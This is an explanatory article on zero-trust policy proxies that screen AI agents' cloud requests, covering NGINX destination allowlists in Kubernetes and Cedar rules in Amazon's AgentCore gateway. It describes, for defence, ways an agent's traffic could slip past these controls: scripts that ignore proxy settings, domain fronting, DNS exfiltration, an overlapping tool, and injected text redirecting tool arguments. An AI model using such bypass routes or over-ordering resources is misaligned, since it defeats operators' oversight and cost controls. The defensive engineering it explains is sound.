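# How zero-trust policy proxies screen and block the cloud requests of AI agents

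## What a policy proxy is and what it can see of an agent's requests

A policy proxy is a program that sits between an AI agent and the cloud services the agent uses. It checks each of the agent's requests against written rules, then forwards, holds or blocks it. Vendors usually sell such programs as "gateways". An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling software tools and services, choosing its own steps. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computers, storage and databases over the internet. A cloud request is a message sent to a provider to get something done, such as starting a machine or reading a file.

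Companies already connect agents to the systems that run their business. *Zero Trust for Agentic Pipelines That Touch Cloud Production* (Patel, 2026) describes agents that read alerts, change configurations and call cloud services without waiting for a person. Patel, an engineer at Broadcom, compares them to junior engineers who are quick and willing but short on judgement.

### From a goal to a cloud request

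A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry out any action in a cloud. Developers give the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. To use one, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The program around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Many tools now follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for discovering and calling them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

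The provider normally receives none of this conversation, only a web request with proof of a credential, the secret that ties a request to an account. On Amazon's cloud, the tool's software signs the request with a secret key, and Amazon recalculates the signature to check that the sender holds the key and that nobody altered the request on the way. Other providers rely more on short-lived tokens. The agent may hold the credential itself, for example in a file on the machine where it runs. Alternatively, the tool or a proxy may add the credential after the agent makes its call, so that the agent never has the secret.

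This separates roles that used to be combined. Surapani and colleagues point out that the person who wanted the task done, the model that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. This separation can lead to what security researchers have long called the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something that the original requester had no right to ask for.

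An agent might run a software company's tests every night. It needs at most four small machines, which it starts in one region (one of the cloud provider's geographic groups of data centres). One night it uses a valid credential to request sixteen machines in the same region, each with eight graphics processors (GPUs), for a total of 128 GPUs. The request would look the same whether a developer had just added tests that need GPUs or the agent had gone badly off its task.

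### Why a valid credential is not enough

A credential establishes who is asking and what that identity can reach, but it carries very little information about what the current task needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, treats a plan π as within its authority when the permissions it requires, A(π), are all included in the permissions granted, G, or A(π) ⊆ G. If G includes permission to start machines in one region, with no limit on their number or size, the usual order for four small machines and an order for sixteen large ones both pass, because they require the same permission.

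Administrators can narrow G, for instance by limiting the types of machine. But a credential issued in advance for months of nightly work has to cover whatever that work might involve. Restrictions also get lost between what a person intends and what the credential allows. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail, so the mail service, even though it checks the credential correctly, would let the agent send the summary to Bob as well.

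Credentials are also a poor way to limit how many times an action happens in total. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which hands the job to two other agents, each with the same permission. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The same can happen when an agent retries a purchase because the reply to its first request was lost.

Patel advises adding limits outside the credential: approved resource types, approved hours, and a person's consent for risky changes. This is a practitioner's recommendation, and he offers no measurements to support it. The limit on hours would not restrain the test agent, whose job is to start machines at night.

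### Zero trust

These proxies follow a security model called zero trust. Companies used to put a firewall around the internal network and give broad access to anyone inside it, so an intruder who got past the firewall could move between systems fairly freely. The usual reference on zero trust is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines zero trust as a collection of ideas for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owners must treat as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each requester the minimum access its work needs.

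In a zero-trust system, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. The decision point has two parts. The policy engine checks the request against the rules and the organisation's information about the requester, including its identity, the state of its machine and sometimes its past behaviour. The policy administrator then instructs the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The enforcement point blocks any request that hasn't been approved, which engineers call default deny. A policy proxy is an enforcement point, and in many products it also contains the decision point.

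Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport. Everyone goes through a security check into the boarding area, where passengers, staff and crew mix and all count as trusted. The checkpoint can't control what people do after they pass it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible, with the check close to whatever it protects.

The document is less firm about how often to check. Its definition refers to decisions per request, but one of its seven principles grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference may not matter much for a person at a keyboard. But an agent can send many requests in one session, and a check at the start of the night would cover all of them, including the order for sixteen machines.

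In the 2020 document, Rose and colleagues apply the word "subject" to people, applications and other non-human entities that request access, and NIST's later implementation guide has a use case for interactions between services. When Rose and colleagues discuss artificial intelligence, though, they mean software that helps to run the security system itself. They wrote that how such software should prove its identity was an open issue. They also warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no right to do, and that agents might face weaker identity checks than people, such as a simple key where a person would need a second factor. Both worries largely apply to present-day agents too. Patel's remedy is to give every agent its own identity, never a shared human login, and to separate agents that only observe or advise from "operator" agents that can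 act, such as the test agent.

The business therefore depends on the proxy. Rose and colleagues note that a whole enterprise could stop working if the policy engine becomes unreachable. When a proxy's check breaks, the proxy can either fail closed, refusing every request, or fail open, letting every request through and giving no protection while the fault lasts.

### The reference monitor

The requirement that a check cover everything is much older than zero trust. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, dealt with computers that people with different security clearances wanted to share. A barrier around the machine was useless against a malicious user who had a legitimate account and could write programs. An agent is in a similar position, since it also has legitimate access and can often write and run code.

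Anderson proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use other programs, data or devices against a list of what the user running the program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user, a column for each file or device, and the permitted operations in the cells.

Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus, and people then have to protect and verify it just as strictly. It must be tamper-proof, because tampering destroys the validity of the check. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody has grounds for calling the system secure. Anderson had little faith in teams of friendly attackers as a substitute for complete testing, and wrote that if such a team finds nothing,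 the security of the system is unknown.

He then checked whether a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system, met these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off most of the time the operating system was working for a user. If the operating system itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and test attackers had already got through it more than once.

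Security engineers call the first condition complete mediation, which means that every relevant request passes through the check and no other route exists. Rose and colleagues likewise say that resources should be reachable only through an enforcement point. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) offers formal guarantees that hold even if the agent is deceptive or has followed hostile instructions hidden in something it read, because the proof does not depend on how the agent behaves. The guarantees do require that every effect they cover reaches the monitor before it happens, and that the monitor is correct and uncompromised.

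A check in path acts before a request takes effect, while a check out of path reads records afterwards and can only react. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a research system for coding agents, works in path. It intercepts calls to the operating system before they run, so a denied operation never takes effect. It fits Anderson's third condition less well, because a language model decides on requests that its prepared rules do not cover, and nobody can test a language model completely in the sense Anderson meant.

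*Kairos* (2026) describes a problem with in-path monitors that can only release or refuse a request. They must decide immediately, based on what has happened so far, but the right answer often depends on an intention that nobody could specify in advance, so they sometimes refuse legitimate work or release an attack. *Kairos* instead holds effects in a staging area and checks them before they become final. Many proxies do a simpler version of this by holding doubtful requests until a person has reviewed them.

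Even a perfect reference monitor enforces the list it is given, even if the list is bad. If the list allows the test agent to start any machine, the monitor will let the agent do so.

### Three places for the proxy

The conditions do not specify where requests should be checked. Zhou and Zhang conclude that where a mechanism enforces policy determines which operations are visible to it and which effects it can block. Cloud requests can be checked at three main places: the exit from the agent's network, the tool call, and the cloud provider's own interface.

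A proxy at the network exit handles egress, the traffic leaving the agent's environment. If the network has no other exit, traffic from the agent's tools, the scripts it writes and the programs those scripts download must all pass through the proxy. But most of this traffic is encrypted. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that much of a company's traffic, possibly the majority, may be unreadable to network monitoring, which leaves only the addresses at either end and other data about the connection. They suggest using machine learning to sort such traffic into normal and suspicious, but this doesn't reveal its content. To read the payload, the content of a request as distinct from its address and headers, the proxy has to decrypt the connection, inspect it and encrypt it again, and the agent's machine must be set up to accept that.

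A proxy at the tool call can read the payload, which is the tool's name and arguments, without decrypting anything, because the request has not yet reached the encrypted connection. But it sees a narrower range of the agent's activity. *Kairos* stresses that a monitor at this point covers only the actions an agent declares.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists fifteen paths by which an agent's actions can take effect and shows which of them different controls would check. A gateway in front of remote tool servers reliably checks one path, or three if the company also routes its local tool servers through the gateway. Blocking direct network connections closes another path, but it stops good requests as well as bad ones. Controls that don't reach the kernel, the innermost layer of the operating system, all miss five paths, including background processes that keep running after the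 tool call ends. Monitoring in the kernel catches nearly everything, but its records contain no payload.

These figures come mostly from reasoning about designs. Toyoda and colleagues ran real controls and compared the controls' records with kernel-level observations, but their test workload used only four of the fifteen paths. They also drew up the list of paths in discussion with two language models, and a sixteenth may well exist. The exact count doesn't affect the general finding that the controls with the most detail about a request cover the fewest paths.

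A tool's arguments can also be misleading. A tool called "run tests" may take only the name of a test suite and work out internally how many machines to use. Zhou and Zhang add that a tool can start sending data to an outside service without any change to its name or arguments.

The last place to check requests is the provider's interface, where every request to change the account arrives, whether it came from a tool or a script. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts a reference monitor at this point. A broker examines each proposed change, and the cloud refuses changes made with any other credential, so requests that bypass the broker fail. A check here has access to the exact operation, but not to what the person asked for, what the agent had read, or why the agent chose this step. Providers also build similar functions in different ways, as Rose and colleagues observe, so administrators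 at companies that use several clouds have to fit their rules to each one.

Some products span more than one place. According to Toyoda and colleagues, Microsoft's Agent 365 sends calls to registered tool servers through a gateway inside Microsoft's own service, so the check on tool calls runs on the provider's side. The places compare as follows for the test agent's unusual night.

| Place of the proxy | What it can read of the order for sixteen machines | How the order could miss it |
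|---|---|---|
| Network exit | An encrypted connection to the provider's usual address for that region; the whole order if the proxy decrypts | Another way out of the network |
| Tool call | The tool's name and its arguments, including the number and type of machines if the tool takes them as arguments | A script that contacts the provider directly |
| Cloud interface | The exact order and the credential behind it, without the task that led to it | An order to another provider, or a credential outside the check |

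### Broken rules and anomalies

A proxy that can read a whole request still needs something to compare it with. Rose and colleagues distinguish systems that judge each request by itself from systems that also consider the requester's recent history. Their example is an employee in a personnel department who normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. The employee is allowed to make each request, so a system that judges them one at a time may not notice the change. A system that uses history has to keep records on every requester, and people get tired of having to prove who they are when they were only doing their jobs.

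A request breaks a rule if the written policy forbids it, however often the agent has made it before. An anomaly is a request that departs from the agent's usual behaviour, or baseline, whether or not a rule forbids it.

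## An NGINX proxy in Kubernetes: filtering by destination

A destination allowlist, which lists the addresses an agent may contact, is about the simplest rule a proxy can enforce. The proxy checks the address on each request against the list and refuses the request if the address isn't there. It doesn't need to inspect what the request contains.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF, 2026), which hosts Kubernetes, published an open-source design of this kind in July. Kubernetes is a system for running programs in containers, which are isolated packages of software. The idea came from a conversation at a community event, where someone refused to put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on their network because "we don't know what that thing really does". The design limits where the agent's traffic can go and records where it went, but it doesn't settle that worry.

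The trial ran on a single machine with a consumer graphics card. It used four programs: OpenClaw; Ollama, which runs language models locally; NGINX, a web server and proxy; and a collector for OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Because the model ran inside the cluster, the agent didn't need to reach a model company over the internet, so the allowlist could be short. Its two entries were NGINX's own site and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

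### Making the proxy the only exit

OpenClaw has a setting for a proxy address, but the setting is not enough to contain the agent. *Network proxy*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, says the setting covers the agent's ordinary web connections and does not replace an operating-system sandbox. Other programs that the agent starts may ignore the setting, and the agent's IRC chat connections never use the proxy. Rig Research's working notes, *Default-deny egress on GKE Dataplane V2* (2026), add that some programs written in Go ignore proxy settings by default. An agent that writes and runs a script could therefore bypass the proxy by accident.

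CNCF closes this gap with iptables, a packet filter for Linux. Its rules drop all outgoing traffic except what goes through NGINX, which makes the boundary, in CNCF's words, "a property of the architecture, not a policy we hope the application respects". This applies Anderson's complete mediation to a network, but it holds only as long as the agent can't change the iptables rules. Someone who installs OpenClaw on a laptop has no such boundary. Red Hat (2026) notes that the agent then inherits all of the user's network access and can reach every service on the local network and any public address.

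Kubernetes has its own way to write a similar rule. In Rig Research's version, the agent's containers may contact only the proxy and the cluster's DNS service, which translates names into numerical addresses. The DNS exception needs some care because the agent can send information out in the names it looks up. NGINX looks up outside names itself, so an administrator can limit the agent's DNS service to names inside the cluster.

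Listing permitted IP addresses in the firewall, without a proxy, can fail when a service sits behind a delivery network. Rig Research's *Pitfall* (2026) describes an administrator who tried this for the API of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The administrator allowed the address range that Anthropic publishes, but the rule blocked every call because the traffic went first to Cloudflare, a delivery network that stands in front of many companies' sites. Cloudflare's addresses change and serve millions of customers. A firewall rule that sends all traffic to one proxy avoids the problem, because the proxy has a stable address inside the cluster and can filter destinations by domain name.

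### One allowed request and one refused

To fetch a page from NGINX's site, OpenClaw connects to the proxy and sends a CONNECT request with the site's name and a port number, normally 443 for encrypted web traffic. NGINX checks the port and the name against its lists. If both match, it looks up the site's address, opens a connection to it and sends the agent status code 200, meaning success. This creates a tunnel, as NGINX's *HTTP CONNECT forward proxy* explains. The agent requests the page only after it and the site have agreed on encryption keys through the tunnel.

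If the agent tries to reach a file-sharing site that isn't on the list, it sends the same kind of CONNECT request with the new name. NGINX finds no match and doesn't contact the site, so the agent has no connection over which to send a file. In the example configuration in NGINX's *Module ngx_http_tunnel_module*, the agent receives status code 502. If a script bypasses the proxy and tries to contact the site directly, iptables drops its packets. NGINX doesn't log this attempt because the packets never reach it, so the administrator needs a separate logging rule to detect it.

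The code 502 normally means that a server behind the proxy has failed. F5's *Secure and Harden Forward Proxies in NGINX Plus*, a guide from the company that owns NGINX, mentions that a missing DNS server produces the same code. An agent can't tell from a 502 whether the site is forbidden or broken, and might keep trying. A similar gateway from Apache Magpie, another open-source project, returns a 403, "forbidden", with a message that the host is not on the allowlist.

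Administrators also have to write the rules that block requests. F5's guide warns that the minimal configuration accepts requests from anyone and connects to any port on any server. NGINX's paid version has a setting that combines several conditions, but two NGINX manuals disagree about how it works. According to the module reference, every condition must hold for access to be granted, while according to the guide to CONNECT, one is enough. If one is enough, a rule permitting port 443 and a rule permitting two sites would together let the agent reach any site through port 443. The example in the module reference avoids this problem by testing the port and the host separately, so that failing either test blocks the request. It's still worth sending a request that should fail to check that it does.

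NGINX produces an OpenTelemetry record, called a span, for every request it receives. NGINX's *Module ngx_otel_module* lists the default contents, which include the method, target, status code, request and response sizes, and network addresses. The defaults do not include the reason for a refusal, but administrators can add fields. Spans can also share an identifier with earlier steps, which lets an investigator connect a user's message to the outside calls that followed. This requires the agent's software to pass the identifier along and NGINX to be configured to use it, because NGINX ignores it by default.

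The record can be incomplete. NGINX sends spans to the collector in batches of up to 512, queues up to four batches per worker process, and drops any spans beyond that. An agent that suddenly made thousands of requests could exceed this limit, and an investigator would most want the record in that situation. Like any record kept outside the request path, the spans also can't block a request.

### What encryption hides

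Most cloud requests travel over HTTPS, which encrypts them with the TLS protocol. Once the tunnel is open, NGINX copies encrypted bytes in both directions, and according to F5's guide, administrators cannot set rules on the traffic inside. NGINX can read the host name and port and measure the amount and timing of the traffic, but it cannot see the path, headers, body or credential.

The agent's software supplies the host name, so the name can be misleading. In its advice on deploying agents securely, Anthropic warns about domain fronting, in which software names an allowed site in the unencrypted part of a connection and requests a different one in the encrypted part. This works only if both sites share a content delivery network that permits it. The container software company Docker, which runs a similar proxy for its agent sandboxes, considers the weakness inherent to filtering HTTPS this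 way.

To read more, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic. CNCF's NGINX already decrypts messages coming in from users, because it holds the certificate for the agent's own service. A certificate is a signed file that a server uses to prove it owns its name. For outgoing requests, the certificate belongs to someone else's site, so a decrypting proxy makes a substitute certificate in that site's name. It shows the substitute to the agent and opens a separate encrypted connection to the real site.

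The agent's software would normally reject the proxy's substitute certificate as a forgery, so an administrator must first set the agent's environment to trust the certificate authority that signs it. In OpenClaw, this setting applies to the whole process and must be in place before the process starts. Other tools that the agent runs may keep their own lists of trusted authorities, and each list needs the same change.

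In *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying*, McCanna first collected host names from the connections of Anthropic's coding agent, which showed the sites it contacted, but he needed a decrypting proxy to read the exact paths, headers and replies. Decryption also allows finer rules. NemoClaw, NVIDIA software that runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, can restrict which paths and methods requests to model providers may use and which programs may send them.

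A decrypting proxy can also keep credentials away from the agent. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a sandbox that holds only stand-in tokens, which the proxy swaps for the real keys as each request leaves. An intruder who takes over the sandbox gets tokens that don't work anywhere else. But the proxy now holds all the real keys, along with the private key of its certificate authority. Someone who stole that private key could pose as any website to the agent.

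Without such swapping, a decrypting proxy still handles every password and token that passes through it in readable form. Amazon's signed requests are a partial exception because they never contain the secret key. The logs need protection too. OpenClaw's documentation advises operators to record the destination, decision, status and reason, but never request bodies, authorisation headers or cookies.

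### Two orders to one address

The test agent can't do its job unless the allowlist includes the address where its cloud provider accepts orders for machines. On both the normal and the unusual night, the agent names that address in a CONNECT request, and NGINX finds it on the list and opens a tunnel. The agent then sends its usual order through the tunnel on the normal night and an order for sixteen machines on the unusual one. The number of requests need not change either, because Amazon's cloud accepts an order for several identical machines as one request. The spans for the two nights would have the same method, target and status, though their sizes might differ by a few bytes.

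Removing the address from the list would stop both orders, but it would also stop the nightly tests. Decrypting the traffic would help only if the proxy also had a suitable rule. Amazon's interface takes the type and number of machines as request parameters, so a rule about hosts, paths and methods might not distinguish between the two orders. The proxy needs a rule that checks the payload, like those Amazon's AgentCore gateway can apply to tool calls.

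The list does limit the damage somewhat. Cloud providers often have a separate address for each region. When they do, a proxy whose list has only one region's address blocks orders to the others. It also blocks orders to other providers.

But each of the sixteen new machines could also let traffic bypass the proxy. Anthropic cautions that an agent with broad credentials for an allowed domain may be able to use that domain to trigger other network requests or send data out. Ordering machines from a cloud provider is a good example, because they run outside the Kubernetes cluster, where its iptables rules don't apply, and may have their own internet connections. The administrator has to separately restrict the network they start in.

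### A cheap outer layer

Destination filtering works best against hosts that nobody has approved. If a web page contains hidden instructions to send a company's files to an attacker's server, and the agent follows them, NGINX blocks the connection. It can do this without detecting that the instructions are hostile or assessing whether the agent is behaving sensibly. The rule is also short enough for a person to read and check, which suits Anderson's third condition, although NGINX itself is a large program.

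The list depends on trustworthy DNS answers, because a permitted name could resolve to an address inside the company. OpenClaw's documentation therefore recommends checking the IP address after the lookup and refusing internal ranges and the metadata addresses from which cloud machines can obtain credentials. It advises against using lists of host names unless the operator fully trusts the DNS service.

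Rig Research's *Envoy SNI egress gateway* (2026) reports that about 50 lines of configuration for Envoy, another open-source proxy, enforced a list of host names without decrypting anything. Getting ordinary programs to use the proxy was harder. Ordinary proxy clients begin with a CONNECT step, but the successful test had skipped it and connected directly, so Rig Research had to redesign that part. Applying the proxy to the whole cluster also affected the tool that fetches the cluster's own configuration, and the final version covered only selected containers. A central proxy is also a single point of failure, and Rig Research would run two copies to reduce that risk.

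To decide what goes on the list, Gupta suggests in *Egress Control for AI Agents* first running the proxy in a mode that only records traffic, then building the list from that record. CNCF likewise found that its spans held enough information to start writing rules. A person should still review the list, since it will include any undesirable site the agent visited during recording.

Allowlist entries for large shared sites are the weakest. Docker gives the example of the code-hosting site GitHub, where anyone can publish. An agent allowed to reach GitHub for one project can reach all the others, and might use the site to send data out. Gupta calls default-deny egress the most valuable single control for agent security, but also says that an allowlist alone won't stop data from leaving. These are practitioners' judgements, not measurements. CNCF reports no figures for delay and no test in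 which an agent tried to get past the proxy, so its trial mainly shows that the parts work together.

CNCF acknowledges that its design controls network behaviour but cannot assess what the agent intends, so an agent that contacts only approved sites can still make bad or unsafe decisions. The proxy is also one more component to secure and monitor. For example, NGINX 1.31, which brought CONNECT proxying to the main open-source line, also fixed a memory error that could have let an attacker run code, according to Borisov's *Nginx 1.31 Released with HTTP Forward Proxy Support*. CNCF recommends the proxy as one layer alongside identity checks, policy, security monitoring of running programs and safeguards in the agent's own software. Docker relies mainly on the virtual machine around each agent for isolation and adds its network rules as a further layer.

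## Amazon's AgentCore gateway: checking the content of a request for machines

NGINX could not distinguish between the test agent's two orders because it could read only each order's destination address. A proxy that receives the tool call can read the number and type of machines requested and apply a rule to them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers such a proxy in Bedrock AgentCore, its service for building and running agents. The part that holds the rules, Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, has been generally available since 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

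The design treats the model as untrusted. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the check has to sit outside the agent, because nobody can predict a language model's choices with certainty and hostile text in a tool's reply can redirect them. A limit written into a tool's description isn't enough. Conijn (2026), in *Why Cedar Policies Matter for Your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, gives the example of a tool described as approving expenses of up to $50. The model usually follows that limit, but an attacker's text could cause it to send the tool a $2,000 expense.

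### One tool call through the gateway

An AgentCore gateway gives an agent one address for all its tools. It can connect to MCP servers, or present an ordinary web API or a small program running on Amazon's servers as an MCP tool. The administrator attaches to the gateway a policy engine, which stores and evaluates the rules. In NIST's terms, the gateway is the policy enforcement point and the engine is the policy decision point.

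Suppose the gateway offers the test agent a tool called `start_machines`, which takes a machine type, a number and a region. On a normal night the agent calls it to start four `small` machines in `eu-west-1`, Amazon's region in Ireland. The call arrives with a token, a signed statement of who the caller is. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, Amazon's identity service validates the token and rejects forgeries before any policy is applied.

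The gateway then uses the token and the call to build an authorization request for the policy engine. AWS's *Policy Overview* divides this request into four parts. The principal is the caller, whose identifier comes from the token. The action is the tool named in the call. The resource is the gateway, not the machines. The context holds the tool's arguments, here the type, number and region. Other details from the token, such as a username, become tags on the principal, and rules can check those too.

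The engine evaluates its policies and returns either allow or deny. If it returns allow, the gateway forwards the call, and the tool orders the machines with its own credential. If it returns deny, the tool never runs. In *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, Jinno (2026) tested the gateway and received a 403 code with the name of the rule that had blocked his request. Unlike NGINX's 502, this reply shows that a rule stopped the request.

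The token is more reliable than the arguments because, as AWS points out, the model writes the arguments but can't alter what the token contains. The gateway can keep the arguments within limits, but it can't check whether the model had a good reason for choosing them.

The gateway also applies the rules earlier, when the agent asks which tools are available. At that point it has the caller's identity but not the arguments, so it leaves out only the tools that the rules would block for that caller whatever the arguments were. `start_machines` stays on the list because the rules allow some calls to it. If an agent guesses the name of a hidden tool and calls it, the gateway still refuses the call.

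### How Cedar reaches a decision

Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source language for access control. AWS developed Cedar and contributed it to the CNCF in late 2025 (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). Each policy starts with `permit` or `forbid` and states which principals, actions and resources it covers. It can also include conditions in a `when` or `unless` clause.

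AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* sets out how the engine combines the policies, and the method fits in one line. For a given request, let each p be true if a particular permit policy matches it, and each f be true if a particular forbid policy matches it. Then

allow = (p₁ or p₂ or … or pₘ) and not (f₁ or f₂ or … or fₖ)

If no permit matches, the first bracket is false and the engine denies the request, which is called default deny. If even one forbid matches, the second part is false and the engine denies the request, however many permits match. Because a chain of "or"s gives the same result in any order, the administrator can list the policies in any order. Firewalls, by contrast, often apply the first rule that matches, so moving a rule can change what gets through.

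A Cedar policy can't contain loops, so its evaluation always finishes. It also can't store anything between requests or change anything outside itself, so the same policies always produce the same decision for the same request. Cedar has no regular expressions, the compact patterns programmers use to match text, and offers only a simple wildcard.

These restrictions allow software to check the policies without running them. A tool called Cedar Analysis converts each policy into a logical formula and checks whether any request could make the formula true, without trying requests one by one. In one of AWS's examples, a permit requires a customer to be in both the gold tier and the platinum tier because its author mistakenly wrote "and" instead of "or", so no request can match it. Another permit covers orders of at least 100 items and orders of fewer than 100 items, so it applies to every order.

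The analysis can also find two policies that conflict. In AWS's example, one policy permits refunds below $100 for gold customers, while another forbids refunds below $500 for gold and platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they block every refund the first was meant to allow.

The analysis can also compare the old and new versions of a rule. In an example from AWS, a bulk discount excludes limited-edition products, and someone edits the exclusion so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The exclusion now covers fewer orders, so a customer buying 73 limited-edition items gets a discount that the old rule refused. A reviewer could easily miss this because the extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but the analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

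### A rule for the test agent

The example policy below is invented, including its names for the tool, the agent and the machine types. A real policy would include the gateway's full Amazon identifier.

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MachineTools___start_machines",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"test-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
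  principal.getTag("username") == "nightly-tests" &&
  context.input.machine_type == "small" &&
  context.input.count <= 4 &&
  context.input.region == "eu-west-1"
};
```

The first part covers calls to `start_machines` through this gateway by callers who have a valid token. The sign `&&` means "and", so every condition in the second part must hold. The `hasTag` line checks that the token contains a username before the next line reads it.

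| Line of the policy | Usual order: 4 small machines | Unusual order: 16 machines with 8 GPUs each |
|---|---|---|
| Caller has a valid token | True | True |
| Tool is `start_machines` | True | True |
| Gateway is `test-gateway` | True | True |
| Token contains a username | True | True |
| Username is `nightly-tests` | True | True |
| Machine type is `small` | True | False |
| Number is at most 4 | True | False |
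| Region is `eu-west-1` | True | True |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

The unusual order fails two conditions, either of which would have been enough to block it. An order for sixteen small machines would fail on the number alone. The engine denies the unusual order because no permit matches it, not because a policy forbids it.

The gateway also checks that the policy makes sense for the tool. It uses the tools' MCP descriptions to generate a schema, which lists the available tools and the type of each argument. A policy would fail validation if it named a tool that didn't exist or compared the number of machines with text. This check is useful even for people copying from the manual, because some of AWS's examples put two underscores in the middle of a tool's name, while AWS's *Schema constraints* uses three, as does the policy that Amazon's software generated for Jinno.

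### Faults that validation can miss

Suppose `start_machines` has a fourth argument, `network`, which sets the network that the new machines join. The policy doesn't mention it, so the agent can order four small machines in any network, including one with an open internet connection. Default deny doesn't prevent this, because it applies to whole requests and not to individual arguments. Once a permit matches, the gateway forwards everything in the call. The administrator has to add a line to the policy that names the permitted network, and review the policy whenever the tool's developer adds an argument.

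A tool can also have too few arguments. Apart from the content screening that AWS added later, a policy can read nothing about the call except the tool's input, according to AWS. A policy therefore can't limit the number of machines if the tool chooses that number internally, as the earlier "run tests" tool does.

A permit elsewhere in the engine may also be too broad. Jinno wanted a rule that blocked violent messages, but found that default deny then blocked every other message too. He therefore added a policy that permits everything:

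```
permit (principal, action, resource is AgentCore::Gateway);
```

This worked for his test because a forbid still overrides the permit. If an administrator added the same line to the test agent's engine, it would match the order for sixteen machines, and one matching permit is enough to allow the order if no forbid applies. The carefully written policy would no longer limit anything. Cedar Analysis checks for permits like this, but Jinno's command set the service to ignore all findings.

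A wildcard can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. An administrator who wants to allow several small machine types might write `small*`, which would also match a type that someone later names `small-gpu`.

A forbid gives better protection against a careless permit. Conijn uses both for his expense tool: a permit for amounts below $50 and a forbid for amounts of $50 or more. The equivalent for the test agent would be:

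```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"MachineTools___start_machines",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"test-gateway"
)
unless {
  context.input.machine_type == "small" &&
  context.input.count <= 4 &&
  context.input.region == "eu-west-1"
};
```

The `unless` clause only exempts certain orders from the forbid, and those orders still need a permit. The gateway would refuse the order for sixteen machines even if another policy permitted everything. The drawback is that the forbid applies to every caller. If a research team's agent later needed GPU machines through the same tool, no permit could make an exception for it, and the administrator would have to change the forbid.

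The hardest fault to find is a second tool with the same effect. Suppose the gateway also offers `resize_group`, which sets the number of machines in an existing group. The administrator permits it so that the agent can shrink the group to zero when the tests finish, but the agent could also use it to raise the number to sixteen. If the group's template specifies GPU machines, the agent would get machines that the rules for `start_machines` forbid. Cedar Analysis can't detect this because it works from the tools' names and arguments, which don't show that both tools start machines. A person who knows what the tools do has to notice the problem, and could then replace `resize_group` with a tool that only shuts machines down.

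Several small orders could also add up to a large one, which a Cedar policy can't detect because it evaluates one request at a time. AWS has since added Dogwood, a Cedar-compatible language whose rules can depend on earlier requests in a session, though InfoQ notes that policies using this feature lose Cedar's formal analysis.

### Writing rules in plain language

Administrators who don't know Cedar can describe a rule in English and have a language model write the policy. The service checks the draft against the tool schema and then runs Cedar Analysis on it. If either check finds an error, the model uses the error report to try again. AWS says this loop makes the policies significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

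Neither check can establish what the administrator meant. An example in AWS's documentation shows how easily the meaning can shift, although a person may well have written it. The requirement is that refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the policy allows only amounts `< 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. An automatic check would not catch the error, because the policy is valid and allows some requests but not others.

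The same slip in the test agent's policy, `count < 4`, would block its usual order, and someone would notice the next morning. Typing `count <= 40` would be worse, because the nightly tests would run as before and nobody would have reason to look at the rule until the agent ordered too many machines.

English can also be ambiguous in ways that Cedar is not. "No more than four machines" might mean four in each order, four in one night or four running at once. The constructed policy limits each order, which is the easiest reading to express but may not be what the administrator wanted. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* recommends stating the period a limit covers, whose actions count towards it, and whether failed attempts count. A $2,500 limit written as 2500 will also be wrong by a factor of a hundred if the tool counts in cents.

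The newer version of the service splits a document into separate rules and sets aside those it can't enforce. One of AWS's examples is that agents should always act in the customer's best financial interest. This rule contains no condition on a tool or an argument, so AWS would leave it to the agent's instructions, training and evaluations. The test agent's administrator wants the agent to order only the machines that the tests need, but that rule has the same problem, and the limit of four small machines is a substitute for it. If a developer had in fact just added tests that need GPUs, the gateway would refuse a legitimate order.

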